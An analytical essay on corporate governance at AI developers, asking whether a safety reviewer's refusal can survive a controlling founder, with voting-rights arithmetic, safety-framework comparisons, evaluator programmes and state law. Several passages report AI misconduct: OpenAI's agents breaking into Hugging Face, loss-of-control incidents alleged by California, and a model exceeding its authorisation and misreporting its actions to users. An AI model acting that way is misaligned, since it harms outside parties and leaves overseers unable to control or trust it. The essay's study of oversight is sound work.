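Two other American developers give their founders the kind of control that Yan Junjie has at MiniMax. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg is chairman and chief executive and holds about 60% of the votes, a figure from the investment platform Webull in 2026. His special shares carry ten votes each. Solving the earlier formula for weighted voting rights for *a*, the founder's fraction of all the shares, gives

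a = v / (10 − 9v).

With 60% of the votes, Zuckerberg would hold about 13% of Meta's equity (0.6 ÷ 4.6). This is an estimate, since he is not the only holder of ten-vote shares. It implies a gap of about 47 points between his share of the votes and his share of the equity, almost the same as MiniMax's.

Zuckerberg can replace any director at Meta, and no shareholder proposal can pass if he opposes it. The Straits Times reports that in August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety. For years Meta had resisted shareholders who tried to raise these issues at its annual meetings. Even if every other investor had supported their proposals, the proposals would have received only about 40% of the votes.

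Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, became part of his rocket company, SpaceX, in February 2026. Before the merger, SpaceX told the US communications regulator that he held about 42% of its equity and 79% of its votes. The merger and SpaceX's listing later in the year will have changed both numbers. Webull reported in 2026 that a dual-class structure still gives Musk significant voting power. A safety reviewer at xAI who refused Musk would be refusing the parent company's chief executive and dominant shareholder.

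These arrangements are common in the United States. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter's finding that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed there in 2025 had more than one class of shares. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* also names Snap, the owner of Snapchat, as a company whose founder holds extra votes. Investors don't necessarily lose money by accepting these arrangements. Ritter found that technology companies with several share classes had beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with one class trailed by 2.4 points.

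### American and Asian developers compared

The table shows how the four conditions under which a refusal holds apply to the developers whose control is clearest. The Korean example is LG AI Research, whose parent is wholly owned by its holding company.

| Developer | Final decision or appeal | Who can replace the reviewer's protectors | Information and resources | Route outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
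| OpenAI | Nonprofit's safety committee can halt a release | Nonprofit's own board | Briefings by senior managers | Two attorneys general can enforce the conditions |
| Anthropic | Board, most of it elected by a trust | Trustees; founders and employees may be able to overrule the trust | Independent audit committee | Shareholders can sue |
| Meta | Board chaired by Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg | Independent audit committee | Shareholders can sue |
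| DeepSeek | Nothing known | Liang | Promised safety teams | Regulator can order a product withdrawn |
| Moonshot | Nothing known | Yang Zhilin, on the Chinese register | Nothing known | Same as DeepSeek |
| LG AI Research | Internal ethics committee | Holding company as sole shareholder | Budget from the group | Duties under the AI Basic Act |

OpenAI and Anthropic do best on the second condition, that someone the reviewer refuses can't replace the reviewer or the people behind the reviewer. On this condition, Meta is closer to Moonshot than to OpenAI or Anthropic. Moonshot's founder, Yang, might even be weaker than Meta's, because he needs other shareholders' votes to amend the articles of his Beijing company.

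The order reverses on the fourth condition. Chinese regulators can order DeepSeek to withdraw a service without going to court. The two attorneys general can go to court if OpenAI breaks its conditions, but the conditions do not let them decide whether a particular model is safe. At Anthropic, shareholders can sue if the directors fail to balance profit against the public purpose and the interests of people affected by the company. Delaware law lets holders of $2 million of a listed public benefit corporation's shares bring such a case. That is a tiny stake in a company that expected a valuation of $1.5 trillion. But courts rarely second-guess disinterested directors who have made an informed decision.

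### What the legal powers are worth under pressure

The best argument for the American boards is that they can delay a release. OpenAI's committee or Anthropic's Class T directors could refuse a release for six weeks while a safeguard is repaired, and neither chief executive could use a majority of the votes to remove them in that time. At DeepSeek, Liang could replace a resistant board after 15 days.

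OpenAI's board has a further advantage because its directors are not allowed to weigh a severe risk against lost revenue, whereas Anthropic's directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the company's public purpose. Anthropic has warned investors that it might delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of that purpose, NDTV Profit reports. Mowshowitz doubts that the company would give up much. In his reading, it plays down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and argues that it will lose to rivals unless it uses its models to build better ones.

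Sceptics can also point to Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power, which Mowshowitz puts at about $800 billion, against $131 billion in hand. A long delay to a major model could threaten the company's ability to pay. Amazon and Google, which hold non-voting shares in Anthropic, also sell it computing power. Microsoft's leverage over OpenAI in 2023 didn't come from board votes either.

A reviewer who loses a dispute still usually resigns. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems, left in May 2024 after complaining that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". The OpenAI committee that can now halt a release did not exist then. There seems to be no public case of that committee or Anthropic's board stopping a model that the chief executive wanted to release.

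Neither board could easily remove a popular chief executive, probably, and critics who say the boards cannot restrain a chief executive in practice draw most of their evidence from a dismissal. But dismissal is the hardest use of a board's power. A delay requires less courage and gives staff, suppliers and investors less reason to revolt, especially if the directors can show them the failed test. OpenAI's committee and Anthropic's trust give a reviewer a better chance of securing a delay than any founder-controlled board, in Hangzhou or in California. That chance would shrink with each week of delay, as the company lost more customers and revenue.

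## Who has the last word in US safety frameworks

OpenAI's safety committee and Anthropic's trust can protect a refusal only if they hear about it in time. That depends on each company's safety framework, which sets the procedure for a disputed release before any director sees it. At OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, the specialists who assess a model mostly advise, and senior managers decide whether to release it.

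### The four procedures

| | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | Meta, Frontier AI Framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 2, April 2025 | 3.4, 8 July 2026 | 3, September 2025 | 1.1, February 2025 |
| Who recommends | Safety Advisory Group of senior staff | Internal experts, who draft a Risk Report | Staff who prepare the safety case | Research and product teams, with other reviewers as needed |
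| Who decides | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | An internal governance body, such as a safety council | A leadership team |
| Who may overrule | Board and its safety committee | Board, through its general powers | Not specified | Not specified |
| Who must be told | Board's safety committee | Board and trust, after the decision | Government, in some severe cases, as an aim | Not specified |
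| Who may change the document | Leadership, on the advisory group's recommendation | Board, on a proposal from the two deciders and after consulting the trust | Not specified | Not specified |

Google DeepMind and Meta may have revised their procedures since these 2025 versions.

In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards and the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation. The group can recommend approval, further tests or stronger protections, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* pointed out that the framework does not name the group's members, so outsiders cannot tell how many report to the person they advise. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework on its legal duties but kept the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation of its approach.

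Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives a reviewer more authority. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who carries out the policy, decides jointly with the chief executive whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to do in response.

Google DeepMind's decision-making bodies are made up of Google staff. Alphabet, the parent company, sits above them, and its two founders together hold just over half of the votes. At Meta, the leadership team works for Mark Zuckerberg, and the board it might appeal to in effect works for him too.

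### One refusal under two procedures

In the chemical-weapons example, the model fails its test on 20 May, the launch is due on 1 June and the repair would take six weeks.

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group recommends on 21 May that the company wait for the repair. The chief executive can then reject the recommendation and go ahead. The framework forbids releasing a model with "High" capability until its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, but the chief executive also decides whether they do.

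A competitor is also about to launch, which gives the chief executive another way to go ahead. *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) reported that OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without similar protections. OpenAI has promised to announce any adjustment and to keep its protections stronger than the competitor's. The chief executive could also approve a change to the framework itself, after hearing the advisory group's view.

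The board's safety committee can block all of these routes by halting the release. But the framework does not seem to give the advisory group its own right of appeal to the committee. If the committee first hears about the test on 2 June, it can only ask the company to withdraw a model that has already been released.

At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer refuses approval on 21 May. Read literally, the policy requires the officer's approval, so the chief executive cannot go ahead alone. However, the policy has no rule for breaking a tie and does not protect the officer from dismissal. The chief executive could replace the officer with a more agreeable one and go ahead, and the board might learn of the dispute only afterwards.

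The chief executive might also persuade the officer, because the current policy does not make a failed test an automatic bar to release. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. It expects to meet the stricter standard it recommends to the whole industry, but does not guarantee this. Its firmer promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or that have helped double the pace of AI progress. A model could help a chemist make a weapon long before it met either condition.

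Anthropic's chief executive would not have the final decision if the company accepted that the risk was high but relied heavily on the argument that its rivals' models were already as dangerous. The board and the trust must both approve the Risk Report in that case. A chief executive who wanted to avoid that vote would have a reason to argue that the risk was low.

The other way for concerns to reach Anthropic's board is through its staff. At least 200 of them receive the unredacted Risk Report, and anyone can report a breach of the policy anonymously. The company must promptly tell the board about a substantiated breach that involves a material safety risk. But a release approved by both the chief executive and a new officer would probably not be a breach, so staff reporting has the same weakness as MiniMax's whistleblowing policy.

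### The case for executive override and the case against it

People who defend giving the chief executive the final say want one person to answer for the result. If five reviewers share a veto, each can blame the others for a bad release or a needless delay. Anthropic makes a similar point about outside reviewers in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), where it says the safety of its models remains its own responsibility.

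They also argue that a company may need to stop a training run within hours, while a committee may take days to meet. Executives do sometimes slow training. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of it after incidents in which their models misbehaved. She also argues that researchers have no settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might escape human control. A reviewer's refusal may therefore rest on a judgment that other competent people would dispute, which makes it harder to justify giving the reviewer the final decision.

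Critics reply that a reviewer who can only advise has no power in the one case that matters, when the chief executive disagrees. The training slowdowns are not evidence against this, since management chose them. The need for speed does not justify an override either, because a company can let anyone stop a model quickly and still require two people to agree before releasing it. Anthropic's joint decision comes close to that arrangement, and would come closer if the officer could not be removed for refusing.

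The critics also complain that a company can rewrite its limits when they become inconvenient. In its first policy, from 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise and separated what Anthropic would do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do.

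Anthropic's reason was that a developer that paused alone would leave the pace to the developers with the weakest protections, and would lose its ability to do safety research. It conceded that this situation had not yet arisen. In place of the old pledge, it promised to delay a highly capable model in two cases:

- Anthropic has a significant lead and cannot yet make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained.
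- All of its relevant competitors can make that argument, and Anthropic's own protections are weaker than theirs.

The first promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Both promises depend on what Anthropic knows about other companies' unreleased models, and it admits that it will often not know enough.

Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, criticised Anthropic for abandoning its commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz) reports that Dario Amodei responded with a list of costly decisions, including delaying the company's Mythos model and filtering biological content aggressively. Anthropic (2026) had already clarified in April that it could still pause whenever it saw fit.

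But that freedom belongs to management. Before February, a reviewer at Anthropic could argue that releasing an inadequately protected model would break a published promise, but now the reviewer has to persuade the chief executive that the benefits of waiting outweigh the drawbacks.

The chief executive could not make this change alone, since Anthropic's policy requires the board to approve amendments after consulting the trust, but that requirement did not keep the pledge in place. A further revision in April let the trust demand an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. At a company whose founder elects the board, a rule requiring board approval would leave the founder free to amend the policy.

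### Evaluators who work inside the companies

In September 2026, Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic with roughly the same access as employees, and Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun with METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models.

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, but not to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise publicly. Evaluators on the lowest of three tiers need Anthropic's approval to publish.

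In work that began before this programme, METR had extensive access to Anthropic as an outside reviewer. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the models it had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A reviewer at DeepSeek or LG AI Research has no comparable way to dispute the company's judgment in public.

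Anthropic gave METR access but, in the companion study *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details would show competitors how to go faster. Readers therefore have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. Cotra has the same worry about evaluation in general, because she thinks nobody can develop safety standards from judgments whose basis is hidden.

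OpenAI named its own assessors on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study how models behave or how they work internally. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's tests for deception and manipulation.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that OpenAI could in many cases approve the assessors' team members and choose which employees they interviewed. OpenAI could also withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, technical difficulty or intellectual property. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than the access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz agreed in *OpenAI Somewhat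 Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), although he welcomed the choice of assessors and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to invite them.

The published terms don't let an evaluator at either company stop a release. Evaluators' main leverage is publishing their findings, which may come too late. An evaluator who saw the failed chemical-weapons test on 20 May would have twelve days to write up the finding, settle any redactions and publish before the launch.

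### The White House accord and state law

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to four layers of control: internal safeguards, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the committee receives reports from the internal team and the auditor and must make sure the company fixes any problems. The accord is voluntary and provides for no government-appointed auditor or common testing method.

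The accord adds little at OpenAI, where a committee can already halt a release. It could matter more at Meta, where no public rule had given independent directors a role in checking models. But a committee that must see problems fixed may not have the power to hold back a model until they are. Zuckerberg also has enough votes to replace its members on his own, and Elon Musk may be able to do the same at SpaceX, xAI's parent company.

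State governments can act against an AI company without its founder's consent. California sued OpenAI in November, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported. The state's attorney general alleged 80 incidents involving a loss of control, including the July breach in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. A court could order OpenAI to change its practices, but a lawsuit over past incidents does not give reviewers guidance on an upcoming release.

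Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, and a founder could not use shareholder votes to remove that requirement. If the company appoints the auditor, however, the founder might choose one and replace it the following year for being too critical. An annual audit may also examine a release months after launch, so its main value to a reviewer is that someone will later ask why management ignored the reviewer's refusal to approve it.

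Congress could remove this requirement before it takes effect. Mowshowitz describes a draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress, which would override significant parts of state law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for federal legislation that would require auditing and embedded evaluators, making a version of Anthropic's voluntary programme compulsory.

| Outside check | Could a controlling founder refuse or remove it? | Does it bind developers in China or Korea? |
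|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Yes, subject to any contract, because the company invites them | No |
| The accord's external auditor | Yes, because the company chooses the auditor and the accord is voluntary | No, none signed |
| The accord's board committee | Yes, by replacing the directors | No, none signed |
| Illinois audits from 2028 | Not the duty itself, though perhaps the choice of auditor | Only if the law covers them and Illinois can enforce it |

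Whether Illinois's law applies to Asian developers depends on how it defines the companies it covers. California's 2025 law on advanced AI covers developers based on the computing power used to train their models, and its stricter duties apply only to those with annual revenue of more than $500 million, including affiliates' revenue. Under a similar test, LG AI Research would easily exceed the revenue threshold because the revenue of LG's other businesses would count, but its models might still fall below the computing threshold. A Chinese company that met both tests would owe the same duties as an American one, but Illinois would have difficulty collecting a fine if the company had few assets in the United States.

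A Chinese or Korean developer could still invite evaluators voluntarily, as Anthropic did. For DeepSeek or Moonshot, giving an American organisation access to internal systems would be risky while China's internet regulator is investigating whether their data reached the United States. A Korean affiliate would face fewer legal obstacles. LG AI Research could sign an agreement with METR, but its holding company, the only shareholder, could appoint directors who would decline to renew it.

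## Whether concentrated control makes a safety refusal less likely

A controlling founder can turn away outside evaluators, choose the auditor and replace a safety committee. These powers alone don't establish whether founders release models that a reviewer has refused to approve. Reviewers could refuse less often, or chief executives could stop accepting refusals, and outsiders can seldom observe either.

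### One judgement instead of two

Suppose a model is unsafe, and a chief executive who studies the test results misses the danger one time in ten. If the directors must also approve the release, and they make the same mistake equally often but independently, both miss it only one time in a hundred. Directors who owe their seats to a founder may not judge independently, however. If *r* is the chance that they simply follow the founder, the chance of a wrong release is

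0.1 × (r + 0.1 × (1 − r)).

If the directors follow half the time, the chance is 5.5%. If they follow nine times in ten, it is 9.1%, and the board adds almost nothing.

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) shows that requiring two people to approve a project leads an organisation to accept fewer bad projects but also fewer good ones. If the chief executive and the board each independently reject a safe model 20% of the time, the company holds back 36% of its safe models instead of 20%. A founder who overrides a reviewer may therefore be correcting a mistake. The argument against founder control assumes that a wrong release does far more damage than a needless delay, which is plausible for a model that could help someone make chemical weapons and much less so for a chatbot that is sometimes rude.

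Most refusals start with an employee deciding whether to object. Objecting may lead to an awkward meeting or the loss of their job, and they have less reason to risk it if they expect the objection to fail. Under a controlling founder, an objection works only if the founder agrees, and staff who know the founder well can often guess whether that will happen. Ma and Khanna's finding that Chinese independent directors tended to dissent once the chair who had appointed them was gone is consistent with this. A founder whose staff reason this way hears fewer warnings and may sincerely conclude that there is little to worry about.

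Errors may also last longer under a controlling founder. The founder can reverse a mistake faster than a committee could, but if the founder doesn't recognise it, nobody else in the company can reverse it. Once the company has published a model's weights, even a founder who recognises the mistake can't undo the release, because users keep their copies.

### A founder who can afford to wait

The contrary argument is that concentrated control makes a safety refusal more likely. If the chief executive of a company with dispersed shareholders delays a profitable model and a rival takes the customers, investors may press the board to replace that executive. A founder who holds most of the votes does not face that pressure and can give up a quarter's revenue for a reason that investors find unconvincing.

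Whether the founder wants to is partly a question of money. Let *s* be the founder's economic share of the company, *D* the profit the company loses by delaying, *A* the company's expected loss from an accident if it doesn't delay, and *W* the amount the founder would personally give up to spare outsiders the risk. The founder delays if

W > s × (D − A).

If a delay costs the company $1 billion and the expected loss from an accident is $200 million, a sole owner would delay only if *W* exceeded $800 million. For Liang Wenfeng, who held 67.4% of DeepSeek in November 2026, the threshold would be about $539 million. For Anthropic's seven founders, who together own roughly a tenth of their company, it would be about $80 million, because other shareholders would bear most of the cost.

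A founder with a small stake loses less money by acting on conscience or on vanity. If the founders also valued being first at $100 million, the threshold for refusing would more than double for Anthropic's founders, to $180 million, but rise by less than a fifth for Liang. So a wide gap between ownership and control doesn't push a company towards caution or recklessness, but makes its decisions depend more on the founder's character, which is reassuring only to people who know and trust the founder.

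Anthropic relies on a version of this argument without stating it very directly. The cover of its prospectus links its status as a public benefit corporation to AI safety but includes no separate safety reason for the founders' majority of the general votes. That majority adds little protection against a rushed release, because the trust already elects most of the directors. It matters more for amendments, because outside shareholders cannot assemble a majority against the trust without the founders. It does not protect the trust from the founders themselves.

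Even a founder who is secure from investors depends on staff and suppliers, who may be able to undo the founder's decisions. In 2023, OpenAI's staff and a supplier of computing power undid a decision by its directors that no shareholder could vote down.

### Liang Wenfeng on restraint

Liang may be a second example of the argument, because he often talks about restraint. In July 2026, a purported record of his four-hour meeting with investors during DeepSeek's first funding round circulated online. The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* reported that the state-owned outlet Yicai had quoted it, and The Low Down, a newsletter on Asian technology, translated some of the questions and answers. DeepSeek has not confirmed the text, so the remarks are probably best treated as detailed but unverified.

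In the leaked Chinese transcript, Liang describes restraint as a business strategy. He says DeepSeek charges enough to recover the cost of its servers in about ten months and could charge more. It did not chase the users who flooded in during early 2025, and it would rather leave chips, video generation and most applications to other companies. He reasons that a company hoping to take 5% of the world's output will lose to one content with 1%, so the modest company is more likely to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do whatever people can.

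Liang's restraint about profit is therefore meant to help DeepSeek reach AGI, and it doesn't extend to the technology itself. He says he would happily spend all the money from the funding round on chips within six months if he could find enough at a reasonable price. He wants each model to help DeepSeek build the next, and expects AI eventually to develop its own successors. In the transcript, he doesn't mention AI safety, alignment or misuse, and none of the investors asks about them. The closest he comes is discussing models' factual errors, which he calls a product problem that DeepSeek will fix but doesn't prioritize.

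Some of what DeepSeek's founder says would still help a safety reviewer. He tells investors that he doesn't decide everything alone, that he looks for consensus first and that he has limited power to steer it. He also says that setbacks might cost DeepSeek a year but would not stop it. If he means this, he can tolerate a six-week delay, even though DeepSeek prefers to leave two or three months between releases.

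Other remarks give less reason to expect an effective safety refusal. Seeking consensus about what to do next does not give a single dissenter the right to stop it, and Liang says the company has never written down its unifying vision. He expects to keep publishing even DeepSeek's strongest models, so a mistaken release would be permanent. Because each model is meant first to be useful inside DeepSeek, a reviewer who could refuse only public releases would act after staff had begun relying on the model.

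Liang also calls keeping the team together DeepSeek's only core interest and its greatest risk. He says his staff cheered a price cut, but they might object to a long delay, or they might back a reviewer against him, and his voting control wouldn't help him with either.

DeepSeek's founder seems free of his investors. Fortune (2026) carried a Bloomberg report that he had told some prospective investors they would not be signing their agreements as expected, partly because he was frustrated by online reports of his comments. DeepSeek still closed the second round by November. He could presumably also make investors wait because of a failed safety test, but there is no evidence that he has done so.

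### Releases that companies stopped or delayed in 2026

OpenAI, which has no controlling founder, provides the best-documented cases. In August it paused some of its work on Astra, its newest model, for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) quoted Sam Altman's explanation that OpenAI had always promised to act if capabilities outstripped safety and alignment. During the pause, OpenAI tightened network isolation and monitoring and raised its alignment thresholds. It held back some larger training runs for longer, and restarted the biggest on 28 August. According to OpenAI, it also introduced an alignment evaluation that a model like Astra must pass before staff can use it internally.

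A month later OpenAI shelved a model. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quoted Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, as saying that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on telling users what it had done. Jain described a trade-off, since a model that keeps strictly to its instructions may also give up too easily, and GPT-6.1 Astra was more persistent than its predecessors.

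The company named the failure, and the person responsible for safety explained it in public, which is close to what a safety reviewer hopes for. But the account doesn't identify who made the decision, or whether Altman wanted to release the model and gave way. OpenAI's safety committee may have used its power to halt the release, or management may have halted it before the committee had to act. If everyone agreed, the episode tests OpenAI's judgement, not its directors' independence.

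Meta is the natural comparison because Mark Zuckerberg holds about 60% of its votes. On 15 September he wrote on X that Meta had delayed Muse "for several months to focus on safety and security". ETV Bharat's *AI భద్రత కోసమే 'Muse' లాంఛ్ వాయిదా* (2026) reproduces the post in full but doesn't give the original launch date, identify a failed test or name anyone who asked for the delay. It is also unclear which product he meant, since "Muse" covers several of Meta's models. Infobae's *Zuckerberg cree que cada empresa tiene "la responsabilidad para avanzar al ritmo* (2026) describes it as Meta's personal AI agent, while ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) calls it an advanced model.

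Zuckerberg had a reason to tell the story, because he was arguing that each company could look after its own safety just after Dario Amodei had called for the industry to slow down. He wrote that users will not want agents that disobey them, and that companies face heavy liability if their models cause harm. Both incentives are real, and neither depends on who holds the votes. They are weaker when the user is the danger, such as when someone asks for help with a weapon and the model obeys.

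If his account is accurate, a founder with a majority accepted a delay several times longer than the six weeks in the chemical-weapons example. This is evidence that controlling founders don't always rush, but not that a reviewer at Meta could have obtained the delay against his wishes.

| Decision in 2026 | Who controls the company | Reason given | Who decided | Anyone overruled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
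| OpenAI paused some training, August | Nonprofit appoints the directors | Hardening after the Hugging Face breach | Not named; Altman explained it | Not known |
| OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Same | Exceeded its authorisation; poor reporting to users | Not named; head of safety systems explained it | Not known |
| Meta delayed Muse, disclosed in September | Zuckerberg | Safety and security | Not named; Zuckerberg announced it | Not known |
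| Moonshot released a model with weaker cyber skills, reported in November | Yang Zhilin, on the Chinese register | None known; officials had proposed an export ban | Not known | Not known |

Only the last column matters for a refusal, and it is the same in every row. These companies restrained themselves, which a chief executive can do under any ownership structure. Companies without a controlling founder did not all behave alike. Axios reported that Anthropic had insisted, days before OpenAI's announcement, that its safeguards were good enough for it not to slow down, although Anthropic also reported slowing some training after incidents.

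### Why silence from the Asian developers is weak evidence

There is even less evidence for Asian developers. Liang gives investors no example of a model that DeepSeek withheld for safety reasons. The nearest known case at Moonshot is the weaker cyber skills, which government pressure may explain. In South Korea, LG AI Research's account of its reviews lists no refused project. Samsung, SK Telecom, Naver and Kakao have described committees or procedures, but there is no documented case of one stopping a model.

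Refusals may still happen without outsiders hearing about them. Suppose an outsider puts the chance that DeepSeek held back a model for safety reasons this year at 50%. If DeepSeek would keep such a decision quiet nine times in ten, hearing nothing should lower that estimate only to about 47% (0.45 ÷ 0.95). If it would announce half of such decisions, hearing nothing should lower the estimate to 33%. These odds are invented, but when a company rarely discusses its internal decisions, its silence is weak evidence that no refusal occurred.

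Companies' interests also shape their announcements. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public in the summer of 2026, and a reputation for caution may help with regulators and large customers. A company is more likely to publicise a delay that makes it look responsible than a warning it ignored.

### Founder and family control in other industries

Researchers have studied controlling owners outside AI for decades, and their findings don't consistently support either argument. In *Powerful CEOs and Their Impact on Corporate Performance* (2005), Adams, Almeida and Ferreira examined large American companies in the 1990s. They treated a chief executive as powerful if, for instance, the person had founded the company, held all the top titles or was the only insider on the board. Returns varied more at companies with powerful chief executives, who were more common among both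 the best performers and the worst. One would expect this pattern when one person's judgement goes uncorrected, but it doesn't show that these companies perform badly on average.

Some evidence on accidents suggests that owners free from stock market pressure may run safer workplaces. Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2021), in *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, tracked injuries at the workplaces of listed American companies after private equity firms bought them. Annual injuries per 100 employees fell by 0.74 to 1.00, or 11% to 15% of the pre-buyout level. Unlike a founder, a private equity firm usually plans to sell within a few years, but a buyout does replace scattered shareholders with one owner who can dismiss anyone. The firm also has a financial reason to prevent injuries, because they cost the company money.

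Reputation seems to restrain families as well. *Socioemotional Wealth and Corporate Responses to Institutional Pressures* (Berrone, Cruz and colleagues, 2010) studied 194 American companies that had to report their toxic emissions between 1998 and 2002. It found that family-controlled companies polluted less than others, particularly where their operations were concentrated in one area. A family that lives near its factories has to face the neighbours it pollutes, but the victims of an AI-assisted attack could be anywhere, so this motive probably carries over only in part.

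Compliance research is less favorable to founders. In *Causes and Consequences of Earnings Manipulation* (1996), Dechow, Sloan and Sweeney compared companies that the US securities regulator had accused of breaking accounting rules with similar companies that it had not. The accused companies were more likely to have a founder as chief executive and a board dominated by management, and less likely to have an audit committee. Founders' power and weak oversight occurred together in that sample, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

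Banking is perhaps the closest comparison, because depositors and taxpayers bear much of the loss when a bank fails, as outsiders would after a severe AI accident. *Bank Governance, Regulation and Risk Taking* (Laeven and Levine, 2009) compared large banks in 48 countries and found that those with more powerful owners took more risk. The effect of a regulation also depended on ownership, and a rule that made a bank with scattered shareholders safer could make one with a dominant owner riskier. A safety rule written for OpenAI might therefore work differently at DeepSeek.

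The most relevant findings for Korean groups come from the 2008–2009 financial crisis. *Does Family Control Matter?* (Lins, Volpin and Wagner, 2013) covers more than 8,500 companies in 35 countries. Family-controlled companies cut investment more than others and performed worse, apparently because the families' priority was keeping control. Groups also cut investment at one affiliate when another ran short of cash. A group head can fund a long safety delay at an AI unit in good years, but might cut the unit's safety budget if a chemicals business is in trouble.

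These findings apply only loosely to AI. Injuries, emissions and accounting cases happen often enough to count, but a severe AI accident may happen once or never. Founders also tend to keep control at companies successful enough to dictate terms, as DeepSeek did to its investors, so success may explain part of any difference between founder-controlled companies and others. None of the studies measured whether a subordinate's objection stopped a decision, which is the question here.

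### What else differs between the companies

Even a good list of refusals would be hard to compare across countries, because founder control coincides with other differences between companies. Capability may be the largest. By Liang's account, the biggest American models use about 800 billion parameters at a time, against tens of billions in China. He put DeepSeek one to two years behind, with about a twentieth of the computing power. If he is right, its reviewers would have had fewer dangerous results to refuse in 2026 than OpenAI's, though still some, since CrowdStrike reported that hackers had used a DeepSeek model.

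Young companies also tend to have few procedures and founders in control, so a missing safety committee may reflect a company's age. DeepSeek and Moonshot were both founded in 2023, and Liang told investors that DeepSeek had hardly any formal structure and had only just started to build one. Companies also differ in how much they disclose. The host of Liang's meeting asked the investors not to record it or pass on sensitive figures, whereas OpenAI had a named safety official speak to reporters.

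Chinese regulators' powers could make safety refusals more effective at a founder-controlled company than one would expect from its shareholdings, but official backing can also weaken safety. In *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections* (2015), Fisman and Wang found that, among Chinese companies in dangerous industries, worker death rates were two to three times as high at politically connected companies as at others. The gap was smaller in provinces where officials' promotions depended on meeting safety targets. A national champion like DeepSeek might enjoy similar protection, although no one has shown that it does.

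Comparisons within one country remove some of these differences. Zhipu, where no shareholder has a majority, could be compared with DeepSeek and Moonshot, and OpenAI with Meta, if all of them disclosed which releases had been disputed. A change of control at a single company would be better evidence. Anthropic's founders received their majority of the general votes only in November 2026, after the company had delayed its Mythos model. But Anthropic began answering to public investors the same week, so it would be hard to tell which had caused any change in its behaviour.
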